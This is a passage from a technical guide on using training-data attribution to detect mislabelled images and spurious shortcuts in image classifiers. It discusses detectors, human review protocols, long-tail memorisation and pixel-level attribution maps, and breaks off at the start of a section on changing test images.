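Ranking images by their cross-validated loss is very close to ranking them by self-influence. Once a model has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that image is close to zero, so nearly all of the self-influence is the loss when the image is left out. Five-fold cross-validation measures that loss directly, with five training runs instead of one per image. Each run leaves out a fifth of the data, so the result is not identical to leaving out a single image, but the method avoids the Hessian, the damping and the assumption that training reached a minimum.

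A nearest-neighbour detector compares each image's label with the labels of the images that look most similar to it. If eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours are labelled "9" and its own label is "4", the label is suspect. This method needs a good measure of similarity, but it doesn't need a classifier trained on the faulty labels.

### Which detector works best?

*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared these approaches on 17 datasets. It tested the margin method, confident learning, a nearest-neighbour method called SimiFeat, and CINCER, which uses margins to find suspect labels and then shows an expert training images that contradict them. SimiFeat performed best overall and confident learning performed worst.

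The scores are less informative than the ranking suggests. Each is a weighted F1, which averages the F1 (a combination of precision and recall) for wrong labels and for right labels in proportion to how many there are of each. At the benchmark's three error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%, a detector that flags nothing would score 97.0, 85.3 and 45.0, an average of 75.8. The last column below gives this average for comparison with the results for random errors in the image datasets.

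| Dataset | Margin | CINCER | Confident learning | SimiFeat | Flag nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 74.1 | 45.6 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| Clothing-100K | 75.0 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| NoisyCXR (chest X-rays) | 75.2 | 74.4 | 43.2 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

No method did one point better than flagging nothing. The margin method also scored exactly 75.8 on several of the non-image datasets, so it probably flagged almost no images there. Confident learning, by contrast, must have flagged a great many correctly labelled images on CIFAR-10 with no planted errors, because removing the images it flagged cut the resulting classifier's score from 74.3 to 46.0. It still had the highest score of the four on Clothing-100K. The benchmark therefore mainly shows that the cut-offs were bad, and someone who checks images in ranked order doesn't need a cut-off.

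Confident learning can rank wrong labels very well. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) compares it with an audit that uses only the final model. The tests used a small vision transformer and included random errors and real annotator mistakes. On versions of CIFAR-10, the AUC was 0.967 to 0.998 for confident learning and 0.958 to 0.995 for the audit. On CIFAR-100N, where annotators got 41.3% of the labels wrong, the AUC was 0.925 for confident learning and 0.912 for the audit. Confident learning also estimated that error rate more accurately, at 34.7% compared with the audit's 19.2%, but it took four extra training runs.

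These AUCs are far higher than the 0.677 to 0.736 for self-influence on CIFAR-10. The comparison is unfair to self-influence, because its networks were trained on only 1,000 images. But self-influence takes more compute and is harder to set up, so it should at least beat confident learning on the same network and the same errors.

Confident learning has trouble with real errors too. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tests it on 40,000 scanned document pages whose labels had all been reviewed. The review found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or uncertain, while confident learning estimated 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on the model. With its default settings, it found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. Inspecting as many top-ranked pages as there were wrong labels gave a precision of 34.5% to 40.0%, which is about three times the rate from random checking but far below the results for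 CIFAR-10.

This may be because the same mistakes recur, so a model trained on four fifths of the pages learns them and repeats them on the rest. Recurring errors weaken self-influence too. Goswami and colleagues also found that errors that depend on the image or its class are much harder to detect than random ones. A nearest-neighbour method wouldn't help either, because the neighbours would share the wrong label.

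Margins from the normal training run, or the loss under cross-validation, are a sensible starting point for someone who only wants a list of suspect labels. Influence scores are useful for questions that these methods can't answer. The second procedure can find the label errors that contribute to a particular set of mistakes, and scores between pairs of training images can show which other images conflict with a suspect label.

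### Untrained networks also beat chance

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* also uses untrained networks to look for wrong labels. It flipped 10% of the labels in sets of 1,000 images, then computed scores at random initial parameters for a linear classifier and a small network on MNIST, and for a ResNet-9 on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. TRAK, TracIn and influence functions all had AUCs above 0.5, and TRAK's was the highest.

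The paper suggests that even an untrained network's gradients point in directions that would lower the loss. A more specific explanation also applies to TRAK. Its gradients depend on the recorded label, and its inverse matrix gives a high self-influence to an image whose gradient is unlike the others. A 9 labelled "4" has different pixels from most images with that label, so its gradient differs from theirs. A network with random parameters preserves some of that difference. The score then in effect compares an image with others with the same label, much as a nearest-neighbour method would.

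This makes label detection a weak test of attribution methods. Attribution is supposed to measure how training images affected a model, and no training images have affected an untrained model. An AUC above 0.5 therefore doesn't show that a method has traced anything the model learned. Even a high AUC might come mostly from differences between the images, or from the loss.

A better test would report the AUC of the same method on an untrained copy of the network, along with the AUC of the average loss over training. If, hypothetically, TRAK's AUC were 0.73 after training and 0.65 before, only the difference of 0.08 could be due to training. The source of the signal matters a great deal to anyone who takes a good result on flipped labels as evidence that the same scores can explain a model's predictions or find a shortcut, though not to an inspector who only needs the wrong labels to rank near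 the top.

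## Deciding which flagged images are really wrong

When wrong labels are rare, even a good detector can flag more correct labels than wrong ones. In the MNIST test by Jørgensen and colleagues, the detector flagged about 90% of wrong labels and 0.4% of correct ones. The table applies those rates to larger datasets with fewer errors.

| Training set | Wrong labels | Wrong labels flagged | Right labels flagged | Precision |
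|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,791 digits, 10% wrong | 1,190 | 1,071 | 42 | 96% |
| 50,000 images, 1% wrong | 500 | 450 | 198 | 69% |
| 50,000 images, 0.1% wrong | 50 | 45 | 200 | 18% |

In the last row, an inspector opens more than five images for every mistake found.

This optimistically assumes that both rates hold on a new dataset. Real errors are harder to catch than random ones, and cluttered photographs and a long list of classes make correct labels more likely to be flagged. If the detector caught half of the wrong labels and flagged 2% of the right ones, precision would be 20% in the second row and 2% in the third.

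### What people found when they checked

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had five crowd workers check each flagged image from several well-known datasets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose the recorded class alone. Their figures are only a rough guide to what an influence ranking of training images would find, because they flagged images with confident learning and mostly in test sets.

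| Dataset | Flagged | Judged wrong | Precision | Majority for one other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 318 |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 221 |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 1,428 |

Checking the flagged MNIST images was far better than opening images at random, since 15% of them were confirmed errors, compared with only 0.15% of the whole test set. The last column shows that "wrong" covers several kinds of problem. For 36 of the 54 CIFAR-10 images, the workers either reached no majority or agreed that neither suggested class fitted. For 597 of the ImageNet images, they agreed that both classes were present.

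Experts then reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class. They judged 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the unflagged ones to be wrong. More than half of that 16% were images where both classes applied. Excluding these images, the figures are 28% and 7%, so a flagged image was about four times as likely to have a wrong label.

In a more recent audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven annotators to label all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared these labels with an earlier relabelling, ReaL, and found that the two agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. An error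 rate therefore depends partly on the reviewers' rules, and precision measured under one set of rules may not hold under another.

### Why correct labels look suspicious

In one part of Guo's study, all 66 classifiers disagreed with the recorded label on the same 1,892 ImageNet validation images. Of those that the new annotation could settle, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Another 11% had a correct label and showed a single class, but no classifier recognised anything in them. Selecting the same number of images by the lowest average probability that the classifiers gave the recorded label yielded 58% wrong labels.

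Images with several objects are the largest group of false positives here. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. If the model assigns "computer mouse" a probability of 0.3 and divides the rest among the other objects, the residual for the recorded class is −0.7, as large in magnitude as for many images that really are mislabelled.

Overlapping classes have a similar effect on every image they contain. ImageNet has one class for laptops and another for notebook computers. If annotators split the same kind of picture evenly between the two classes, a model that hasn't memorised the images can do no better than predict 0.5 for each class. To fit the recorded labels it has to memorise each one, so self-influence is high throughout both classes. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), a study done with ecologists, examined ImageNet's 269 wild-animal classes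 and found that 11.5% had no clear definition and 11.9% overlapped with other classes. Somebody has to merge such classes or write a definition that separates them, because reviewing single images cannot fix the overlap.

Other correctly labelled images are hard to classify. Northcutt and colleagues give as examples a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, part of an antique sewing machine and a badly drawn 5. Such images remain hard after the label errors are removed. Guo collected 444 difficult images whose recorded class is the only one present according to both relabellings, and 36 other models got only 44% of them right.

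### Rare images that a model has to memorise

Discarding rare but correct images does the most harm. A training set might contain a single photograph of a bicycle from an unusual angle. Nothing else in the data predicts its label, so the model has to memorise it, just as it memorises a wrong label. Memorising the photograph then helps the model classify a similar bicycle in the test set.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this idea, known as the long-tail theory, in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Their memorisation score is self-influence measured in accuracy instead of loss. It is the chance that a model classifies an image correctly after training on it, minus the chance when the image is left out of training. They estimated the score by training thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data. If 98% of the models trained on an image classify it correctly and 20% of the others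 do, its score is 0.78.

On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images (36%) scored at least 0.25, while the crowd workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the test set. Unless the training labels are far worse than the test labels, most of the memorised images must be correctly labelled.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. Removing the wrong labels among them did not make up for losing the useful images.

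In a second experiment on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. Training without the images from these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%, averaged over 100 runs. Nearly all of the drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

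Part of this benefit is an artefact of overlap between the training and test sets. The pairs of training and test images with the strongest influence, above 0.4, were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker than that, and those pairs were mostly different pictures of similar things. The experiment also selected images because they helped a test image, so it doesn't measure the value of a typical memorised image.

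Later work mostly supports the theory. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) removed the most memorised examples and retrained both a deep network and a linear model, which cannot memorise rare examples. The deep network's advantage over the linear model shrank slightly, as the theory predicts. Removing too many examples made both models much worse, because it also removed common examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help a model handle new combinations of familiar features.

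*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation by how accurately a network can predict random labels. On CIFAR-100, this measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores. The paper concludes that less memorisation and better performance on new data are not directly linked. This is a reason not to treat all memorisation as useful, but it does not contradict the finding that deleting rare images lowers accuracy.

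*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that self-influence cannot separate a useful rare image from a mislabelled one. It describes a second score that can help, the training image's largest supporting influence on any test image. If a flagged image of a bicycle strongly supports a correctly labelled test image of a bicycle, it is probably worth keeping. A low score is less informative, because the test set may contain no similar bicycle.

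### A car labelled "car wheel"

Some images have both a doubtful label and a shortcut. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) sorted the images in each ImageNet class by how strongly they showed features that people had judged irrelevant to that class. For "car wheel", one such feature is a car's metal body.

Models usually do better when a feature like this is present, but for "car wheel" accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the images that showed the feature most strongly than on those that showed it least. A car body is also evidence for ImageNet's car classes, and the models tended to choose one of those.

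Wang and colleagues looked at the five classes where this reversal was strongest. Of the tenth of validation images with the most prominent irrelevant features, 80% contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of the lowest tenth. They also found many training images in which another object was more prominent than the labelled one.

A photograph of a whole car labelled "car wheel" therefore has a questionable label and also teaches the model to associate car bodies with wheels. But the 80% includes images with several objects, and many of their labels are defensible because the labelled object is in the picture. A reviewer who sees several such images in a batch should record both classes and report the pattern as a suspected shortcut. Cropping the picture to the wheel would solve both problems, and Wang and colleagues suggest doing this automatically in some cases.

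### Wrong labels that never reach the list

Reviewers who see only flagged images can measure precision but not recall, as Goswami and colleagues note. The expert review of unflagged ImageNet images gives a rare estimate of how many wrong labels a detector misses. Confident learning flagged about 11% of the validation set. If 28% of the flagged labels and 7% of the rest were wrong, the method found only about a third of the wrong labels, even if we leave out images where both classes apply.

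When labelling mistakes are systematic, the model learns them as a rule, which can even reverse the ranking. If annotators recorded 95% of open-looped 9s as 4s, the mislabelled digits would have a residual of only about −0.05 for their recorded class, while the few correctly labelled ones would have a residual of about −0.95. The correct labels would then rank above the mistakes. When a reviewer confirms that a flagged label is clearly right, it is therefore worth checking whether the most similar training images have the wrong label.

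There is some evidence that networks learn annotators' mistakes in this way. Northcutt and colleagues tested 34 networks on the 1,428 ImageNet images for which the crowd workers had agreed on another class. The large network NASNet gave the original, wrong label for 19.6% of them, and the small ResNet-18 did so for 6.5%. Neither had trained on these images, so NASNet may have learned the same mistakes from the training set. Another possible reason is that researchers chose large architectures partly for their scores on this validation set. The candidate corrections also came from a ResNet-50's predictions, which could favour ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family.

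Near-duplicates can also hide labelling errors. In experiments on language models, *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) found an average self-influence of 0.495 for records with near-duplicates and 1.410 for unique ones. A mislabelled image whose copies have the same wrong label is likely to score low for the same reason, so it helps to search for near-duplicates first and review them together.

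Scores from the last layer alone may miss even isolated mistakes. When Feldman and Zhang kept the trained features fixed and retrained only the last layer, the number of CIFAR-100 images with a memorisation score above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38, because the network had already memorised almost all of those labels while learning the features.

### Reviewing in batches

These results suggest the following procedure:

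1. Write down what each class includes, and settle overlapping classes before opening any images. Volkov and colleagues had to revise their definitions repeatedly as new cases came up, so allow time to go back over early batches.
2. Take the images in order of their average rank over several seeds, in batches of about 100.
3. Hide which label is the recorded one. Show the recorded class and the model's preferred class in random order, with sample images of each.
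4. Have two people answer independently. They can choose either class, "both labels defensible", "neither" or "cannot tell". A third person settles disagreements.
5. Relabel an image when the reviewers agree on another class, and keep the old label on file. Remove an image only if no class fits.
6. Calculate the precision of each batch, and stop by a rule chosen in advance.

Hiding the recorded label stops reviewers from deferring to it, but the two suggested classes can still influence their answers. In the ImageNet check, crowd workers chose the model's class for 25% of flagged images, while experts chose it for 18% and answered "neither" more often. The workers also misjudged an image of a camel spider, which is neither a tick, as it was labelled, nor a scorpion, as the model suggested.

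A single reviewer is not enough. The experts initially agreed on 77% of the ImageNet images. Guo had one person label images blind, and that person marked 28% as unclear and missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, also judged labels. On difficult ImageNet images, they were right about 86% of the labels they both marked as wrong, and they caught 68% of the errors. On ImageNet-A, they caught only 1 of the 14 errors that the human reviewer had found. A model can provide a second opinion, but only after it has been tested on the same kind of images.

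Relabelling a rare image keeps it in the dataset and corrects what the model learns from it. Deleting flagged images often does little to improve the classifier. Goswami and colleagues tested four detectors by removing the images each one flagged. For three of them, the resulting classifiers did about as well as those trained on the uncleaned data.

Here is an invented first batch of 100 images from a training set of 50,000:

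| Verdict | Two reviewers agree | After the third reviewer | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label is right | 30 | 34 | Keep |
| Another class is right | 44 | 47 | Relabel |
| Both labels defensible | 12 | 14 | Keep, and record the second label |
| No class fits | 4 | 4 | Remove |
| Disagreement or cannot tell | 10 | 1 | Keep, and mark as unresolved |

Of the flagged images, 47 belong to another class and 4 belong to none, which gives a precision of 51%. Counting the "both labels defensible" images as wrong would raise it to 65%, so every batch has to use the same rule for them.

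Suppose the review stops after two consecutive batches with a precision below 10%, and the next four batches contain 38, 22, 9 and 7 wrong labels. The review would end after 500 images, with 127 wrong labels found. Requiring two low batches makes it less likely that the review stops early by chance, since a batch drawn at a true precision of 15% would fall below 10% about one time in 18. If each of the two reviewers took 67 seconds per image, the average for the ImageNet experts, they would spend almost 19 hours in total.

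Batches with few errors show that the ranking has stopped being useful, but the remaining data may still contain errors. To estimate how many, the reviewers can check 300 random images from the 49,500 they haven't reviewed. If 3 have wrong labels, the best estimate is that about 495 errors remain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 1,430. By that estimate, the ranked review found only about a fifth of the errors.

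An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a reviewer who relies on one can't keep adding random images until it looks narrow enough. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) instead uses confidence sequences, which stay valid whenever the reviewer stops. The method samples more heavily from groups of records whose correct labels are most uncertain, then adjusts the estimate for the uneven sampling. On 33,403 wildlife records, it needed a median of 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method of this kind. A margin of two points is too wide when only about 1% of labels are wrong. With simple random sampling, a margin of half a point would require about 1,500 images, three times as many as the ranked review.

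## Tracing wrong predictions to a shared background or mark

Researchers look for a shortcut by taking a mistake the model makes repeatedly and comparing the training images that attribution links to it, because no single image is enough to reveal one.

### From repeated errors to a suspected mark

1. Collect test images with the same true class and the same wrong prediction, such as all the cows that the model calls sheep. Set half of them aside.
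2. For each remaining image, rank the training set with a normalised score such as the gradient cosine, using the true label, and keep the ten most harmful images. A raw-gradient score would mostly return high-loss images, such as mislabelled cows.
3. Lay the retrieved images out next to random training images of the same class. Write down anything the retrieved images share besides the animal, such as a background, a border or a camera angle.
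4. Count how often that feature occurs among the retrieved images, in their class as a whole and in the other classes.
5. Repeat the retrieval and the count with the test images from step 1 that were set aside.

Step 5 is there because anyone who studies a hundred pictures will find something that many of them share. It is only a partial check, since the same training images may appear again.

Here are some invented counts for the cows and the wire fence:

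| Images | Number | Behind a fence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved training sheep | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| Random training sheep | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Random training cows | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| Test cows that the model calls sheep | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Test cows that the model gets right | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Fences are ten times as common in the training images of sheep as in those of cows, so fences and the sheep label are correlated in the data. Fences are also much more common in the retrieved sheep images than in sheep images in general. The ranking therefore favours images with fences, or with something that goes with them, such as one particular farm. The last two rows connect the fences to the errors.

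A missing mark can also cause errors. The model might call a sheep in an open field a cow because there is no fence. The most harmful training images are then pictures of cows, which rarely show fences either, so the inspector also has to look at the supporting images. In the last two rows, the pattern would be reversed, with fences rarer among the misclassified sheep than among the others.

These counts don't prove that the model uses the fence, because a network can register a fence without relying on it.

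### One retrieved image or many

About one in five horse pictures in PASCAL VOC has the tag, so if the top training image for an error is a tagged horse, that could easily be chance. In a random sample of ten horse pictures, eight or more would have the tag only about once in 13,000 samples.

That calculation treats the ten images as independent, but they may not be. Photographs from one series share their lighting, setting and camera as well as any tag. A similarity score tends to retrieve them together, so near-duplicates should count as one image.

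The same training image can also be retrieved for several test images. *Responsibility* (2022) describes a simple model that misclassified 70 of 600 test images from Fashion-MNIST. Seven of the 70 were pullovers that the model called coats, and for six of them the most influential training image was the same picture, which looked much like the pullovers but belonged to another class. Six retrievals of one confusing picture are evidence about that picture, not about a pattern across the class, so step 4 should count each training image only once.

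### Finding the part of a training image that mattered

A retrieved photograph may contain a sheep, a fence, some grass and the sky, and an influence score doesn't show which of them mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, by Aziz Bacha and Thomas George, addresses this by mapping the influence onto the pixels of the training image.

The first example is a linear regression with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights, which is small enough to solve exactly. The true rule is $y = x_1 + x_2$, but every training point has $x_2 = 0$ except $(0, c)$. For a test point $(0, t)$, the model predicts $tc^2/(c^2+\lambda)$, which comes entirely from the second feature of that training point. With $c = 2$, $t = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the prediction is 2.4. Ordinary attribution identifies the training point, and training feature attribution also identifies the feature.

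A deep network has no such exact split, so Bacha and George use a gradient instead. They take the cosine score between a training image and a test image and differentiate it with respect to the training image's pixels $x_i$:

$$\text{map} = \nabla_{x_i}\cos(z_i, z).$$

Write $u$ and $u_i$ for the gradients of the test and training images, each divided by its length, and $c$ for their cosine. The entry for pixel $k$ is then

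$$\frac{1}{\lVert g(z_i)\rVert}\,(u - c\,u_i)^\top\,\frac{\partial g(z_i)}{\partial x_{ik}}.$$

A pixel gets a large value if changing it would turn the training image's gradient towards or away from the test image's gradient. Suppose the test gradient is (0.6, 0.8) and the training gradient is (3, 0), so the cosine is 0.6 and $u - c\,u_i$ is (0, 0.8). If brightening one pixel changes the training gradient by (0.5, 0), the gradient gets longer but keeps its direction, so the pixel's value is zero. If brightening another pixel changes it by (0, 0.3), the gradient turns towards the test gradient, and that pixel's value is 0.8 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.08.

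Each map is computed for one pair of images and requires second derivatives, so it makes sense to compute maps only for images that the ranking has already retrieved. The raw maps are noisy, so Bacha and George average them over 50 copies of the training image with random noise added. On a vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the maps have visible blocks.

They chose the cosine partly because influence functions often returned outliers, the problem that relative influence was designed to reduce.

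The map also depends on the test image. For a training photograph of a person and a dog, the map highlights whichever of the two the test image shows. In another example, the model misclassified a sheep as a dog. One of the two most harmful training images showed a dalmatian that resembled the sheep. The other showed a dog and a sheep together, and its map highlighted the dog.

To test the maps on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they took the 20 most supporting images from the other 10%, for 1,000 pairs in total. They kept only the top-ranked pixels of each supporting image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average and trained for one step on the result. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen pixels. The table shows the average change in the test image's loss.

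| Pixels kept | Top-ranked pixels | Random pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.161 more than keeping a random 20%. About half of that gap comes from the random pixels raising the loss. Scattered pixels on a flat background are unlike anything in the training set and may mislead the network, so a random connected patch would be a fairer comparison. The top 20% also lowered the loss only about a third as much as the whole image did, and less than the top 10% did.

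The maps contain some information, since the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero at every setting up to 60%. But the intervals treat the 1,000 pairs as independent, although the pairs come from only 50 test images, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The test also doesn't distinguish a map that is specific to the pair from one that only highlights the main object in the training image.

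### The red-square experiment

Bacha and George also computed pixel maps in their experiment with red squares on the training images of sheep. They had fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, and the model often mistook test sheep, which had no square, for cows.

For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM, a standard pixel map for test images, mainly highlighted the sheep because the picture contained no square. A second kind of map, made for the top-ranked training image, highlighted the square in that image.

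The high ranking of sheep with squares is weak evidence by itself. If every training sheep had a square, any ranking that favoured sheep would return sheep with squares, and the paper doesn't report what share had them. Features in the last layer of a ResNet are never negative, so when there are two classes, only images labelled "sheep" can support a test sheep.

The experiment would be harder if half the training sheep had no square. Those sheep would look more like the test sheep, which also had no square, so they would probably rank first. When an error comes from a missing mark, the ranking may reveal the mark only if nearly the whole class has it.

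The case for the method therefore depends on the pixel map, and the paper shows only one for this experiment. The map also doesn't show whether the square increased or decreased the similarity between the two images in the model. A gradient measures the effect of slightly changing a pixel's colour, which can be quite different from the effect of removing the square. Painting over the square in the training image and recomputing the score would test this directly. If the cosine rises, the square was making the training image less similar to the test image.

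In an appendix, Bacha and George used the dogs, ships and automobiles in CIFAR-10 and varied the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps, training a new network each time. They then put the patch on test ships to see whether the model would classify them as dogs. At each step, they took five patched ships and the ten most harmful training images for each ship, and measured how many of the top 10% of pixels in the maps fell inside the patch.

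As the share of patched dogs rose, the model misclassified more of the patched ships, and more of the top pixels fell inside the patch. This is better evidence than a single picture, because the maps changed along with the model's behaviour. But the number of top pixels inside the patch may have risen because the ranking retrieved more patched dogs, because the maps of patched dogs concentrated more on the patch, or both. Reporting the two separately would show how much the maps contribute. Another useful test would be to put the patch equally often on every class, so that it is just as visible but useless for classification, and check that the top pixels no longer concentrate inside it.

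In the appendix, the patch is in the test image, so an ordinary pixel map might also have found it. The sheep example is still the only evidence that training feature attribution can find a cause that is absent from the test image.

Marking only part of a class makes it possible to tell whether a ranking responds to the mark or only to the class. If 20% of the dogs have a patch, a ranking that merely favours dogs will return about 20% patched images, and anything well above that comes from the patch. The shortcut test by Yolcu and colleagues works this way. Gradient cosine did well on MNIST, but on Animals with Attributes 2 every method except DualDA did badly.

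### Paired maps of the test and training images

Yolcu and colleagues also map the pixels, but in both the training image and the test image. Their DualXDA framework starts from the DualDA score, $\lambda_{ic}\, f_i^\top f$, which is a sum with one term for each feature. A feature contributes a lot if it is strong in both images. DualXDA then uses layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique Bach and colleagues used to find the horse tag, to trace these contributions back through the network to the pixels, separately for each image.

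The propagation keeps the total roughly constant from layer to layer, so these maps, unlike gradient maps, divide up the score. Summing a test image's maps over all training images gives approximately the ordinary map for that test image.

In one example, a model correctly classified a photograph of a wolf, but the ordinary map marked the wolf's eyes and snout as evidence against "wolf". The strongest opposing training images were all foxes, and the paired maps highlighted the eyes and snout in both the foxes and the wolf. Some of the supporting wolves also had clearly visible snouts, and for those images the snout counted as evidence for "wolf". The model had evidently learned that this kind of face is more typical of foxes. This is a real difference between the animals, but the same comparison would also work for a shortcut such as a fence in the background.

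Yolcu and colleagues erased parts of a handwritten 2 from MNIST and recomputed the scores of its five most supporting training images. Three of these had a similar arc at the top, and two did not. Erasing the arc from the test image cut the scores of the first three by about 67% and of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base instead cut them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The differences are in the direction expected from the maps, but they are modest and come from one test image. An inspector could similarly erase a suspected mark from a test image and check which training images' scores fall the most.

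Looking at maps one pair at a time is slow for a large dataset. Yolcu and colleagues therefore describe a way to measure how much of a score passes through a chosen concept. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 in feature space that represents the concept, that part of the score is

$$\lambda_{ic}\,(f_i^\top v)(f^\top v).$$

If the suspected background is a fence, one could estimate $v$ from images with and without fences, then compute this part for every training image. The published example uses single neurons on a picture of a turtle. One neuron responded to dome shapes of all kinds, including helmets and lamps, so a direction may represent more than its name suggests.

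### Grouping errors by influence

A model may misclassify cows as sheep for several different reasons. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (2023) treats misclassified images as a sign of a systematic error only if enough of them lie close together, and leaves the rest ungrouped. The user decides what counts as close.

Two misclassified images can be defined as close if their lists of influence scores over the whole training set are similar. Two cows that look quite different would then be close if training images of fenced sheep pushed both towards "sheep". Comparing full lists is better than comparing only the top ten scores, because two errors with the same cause can have different fenced sheep in their top ten.

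*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) applies a similar idea to news articles. It takes training articles that models often got wrong over 20 training runs, and treats two articles as close if one strongly supports the other. This produced 31 clusters of at least three articles. One contained stories about the Ryder Cup, a golf tournament, with the conflicting labels "World" and "Sport". Clustering can expose a repeated labelling mistake that is easy to miss when checking articles one at a time. Because the method grouped training examples of text, the result only indirectly supports grouping test images.

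Other methods group errors by input features, without using influence. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) checked whether such clusters correspond to separate faults. In one test, retraining on one cluster mostly helped that cluster (72%, against 21% for the other clusters). The gap was narrower on another dataset (85% against 42%), so some clusters probably share part of their cause. An inspector could use feature clusters in step 1 and attribution from step 2 onwards.

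### Shortcuts that nobody planted

There is little evidence that attribution can expose a natural background shortcut. The closest examples come from the DualXDA maps. For the wolf, all the top supporting images showed wolves in grass or leaves, and parts of the test image's background counted in favour of "wolf". For an ImageNet photograph of a bee house, a beekeeper's hat counted in favour of the class, but only when the training image showed a similar hat. Scuba divers' masks stood out in the same way. These features could all be shortcuts, but Yolcu and colleagues did not test whether the model relied on them or compare how often they occur inside and outside the class.

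Better-documented natural cases, such as the horse tag, were found with other methods. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) looks for a direction in feature space that separates a class's errors from its correct predictions. On ImageNet, it found that models depended on the coat colour of red wolves and on whether a person was holding the fish in pictures of tench.

The same paper examined chest X-rays without pleural effusion. Some X-rays are taken from front to back, often because the patient is too ill to stand. Front-to-back scans made up 38% of the class, 55% of the scans that the model got wrong and 60% of those that the method flagged. The overall error rate was 12.6%, so the model got about 18% of the front-to-back scans wrong and about 9% of the others.

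The model may have learned to associate the front-to-back view with disease, or these scans may be harder to read. Attribution could help separate the two explanations. If the view is a shortcut, the most harmful training images for these errors should be front-to-back scans with an effusion, and these scans should appear more often than their share of the effusion class would predict.

### What people can recognise in a few images

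Retrieved images are useful only if someone notices what they have in common. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who had not been warned did not reliably reject the faulty models.

Part of the difficulty is that a handful of images gives little information. Suppose a tag appears on 20% of a class and on 60% of the images that a ranking retrieves. Five retrieved images would contain three tags on average, but five random images from the class would contain three or more about 6% of the time. With 20 retrieved images the average is 12 tags, and 20 random images would contain that many only about once in 10,000 draws. Either way, the viewer needs to know how common the tag is in the class. Retrieving wolves in grass is weak evidence of a shortcut if nearly every wolf in the training set is in grass, which is why step 3 puts random images of the class beside the retrieved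 ones. Mixing the two sets and asking a second person to sort them would be a stricter test.

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (Nguyen, Kortukov and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who build or use machine-learning systems in fields such as healthcare and recruitment. None of them used training-data attribution. One developer doubted that a single training example would be informative in a large dataset and wanted relevant data at a "collection level", which fits the case for counting patterns.

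A doctor in the study complained that a highlighted region on an X-ray does not explain why the model chose one diagnosis over another. Maps of opposing training images, like the foxes in the wolf example, come closer. But the same doctor had hardly any time to look at explanations and called back-and-forth interaction with a system "absolutely unrealistic". A developer relied on the business side to tell whether a model was behaving correctly. The person who lays out the retrieved images may therefore need help interpreting them, because a radiographer is far more likely than a programmer to notice that most of the scans were taken from the front.

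## Confirming a shortcut and repairing the dataset

The counts in the fence example show only a correlation. To find out whether the model uses the fence, somebody has to add or remove fences in the test or training images and see whether the predictions change.

### Changing the test images

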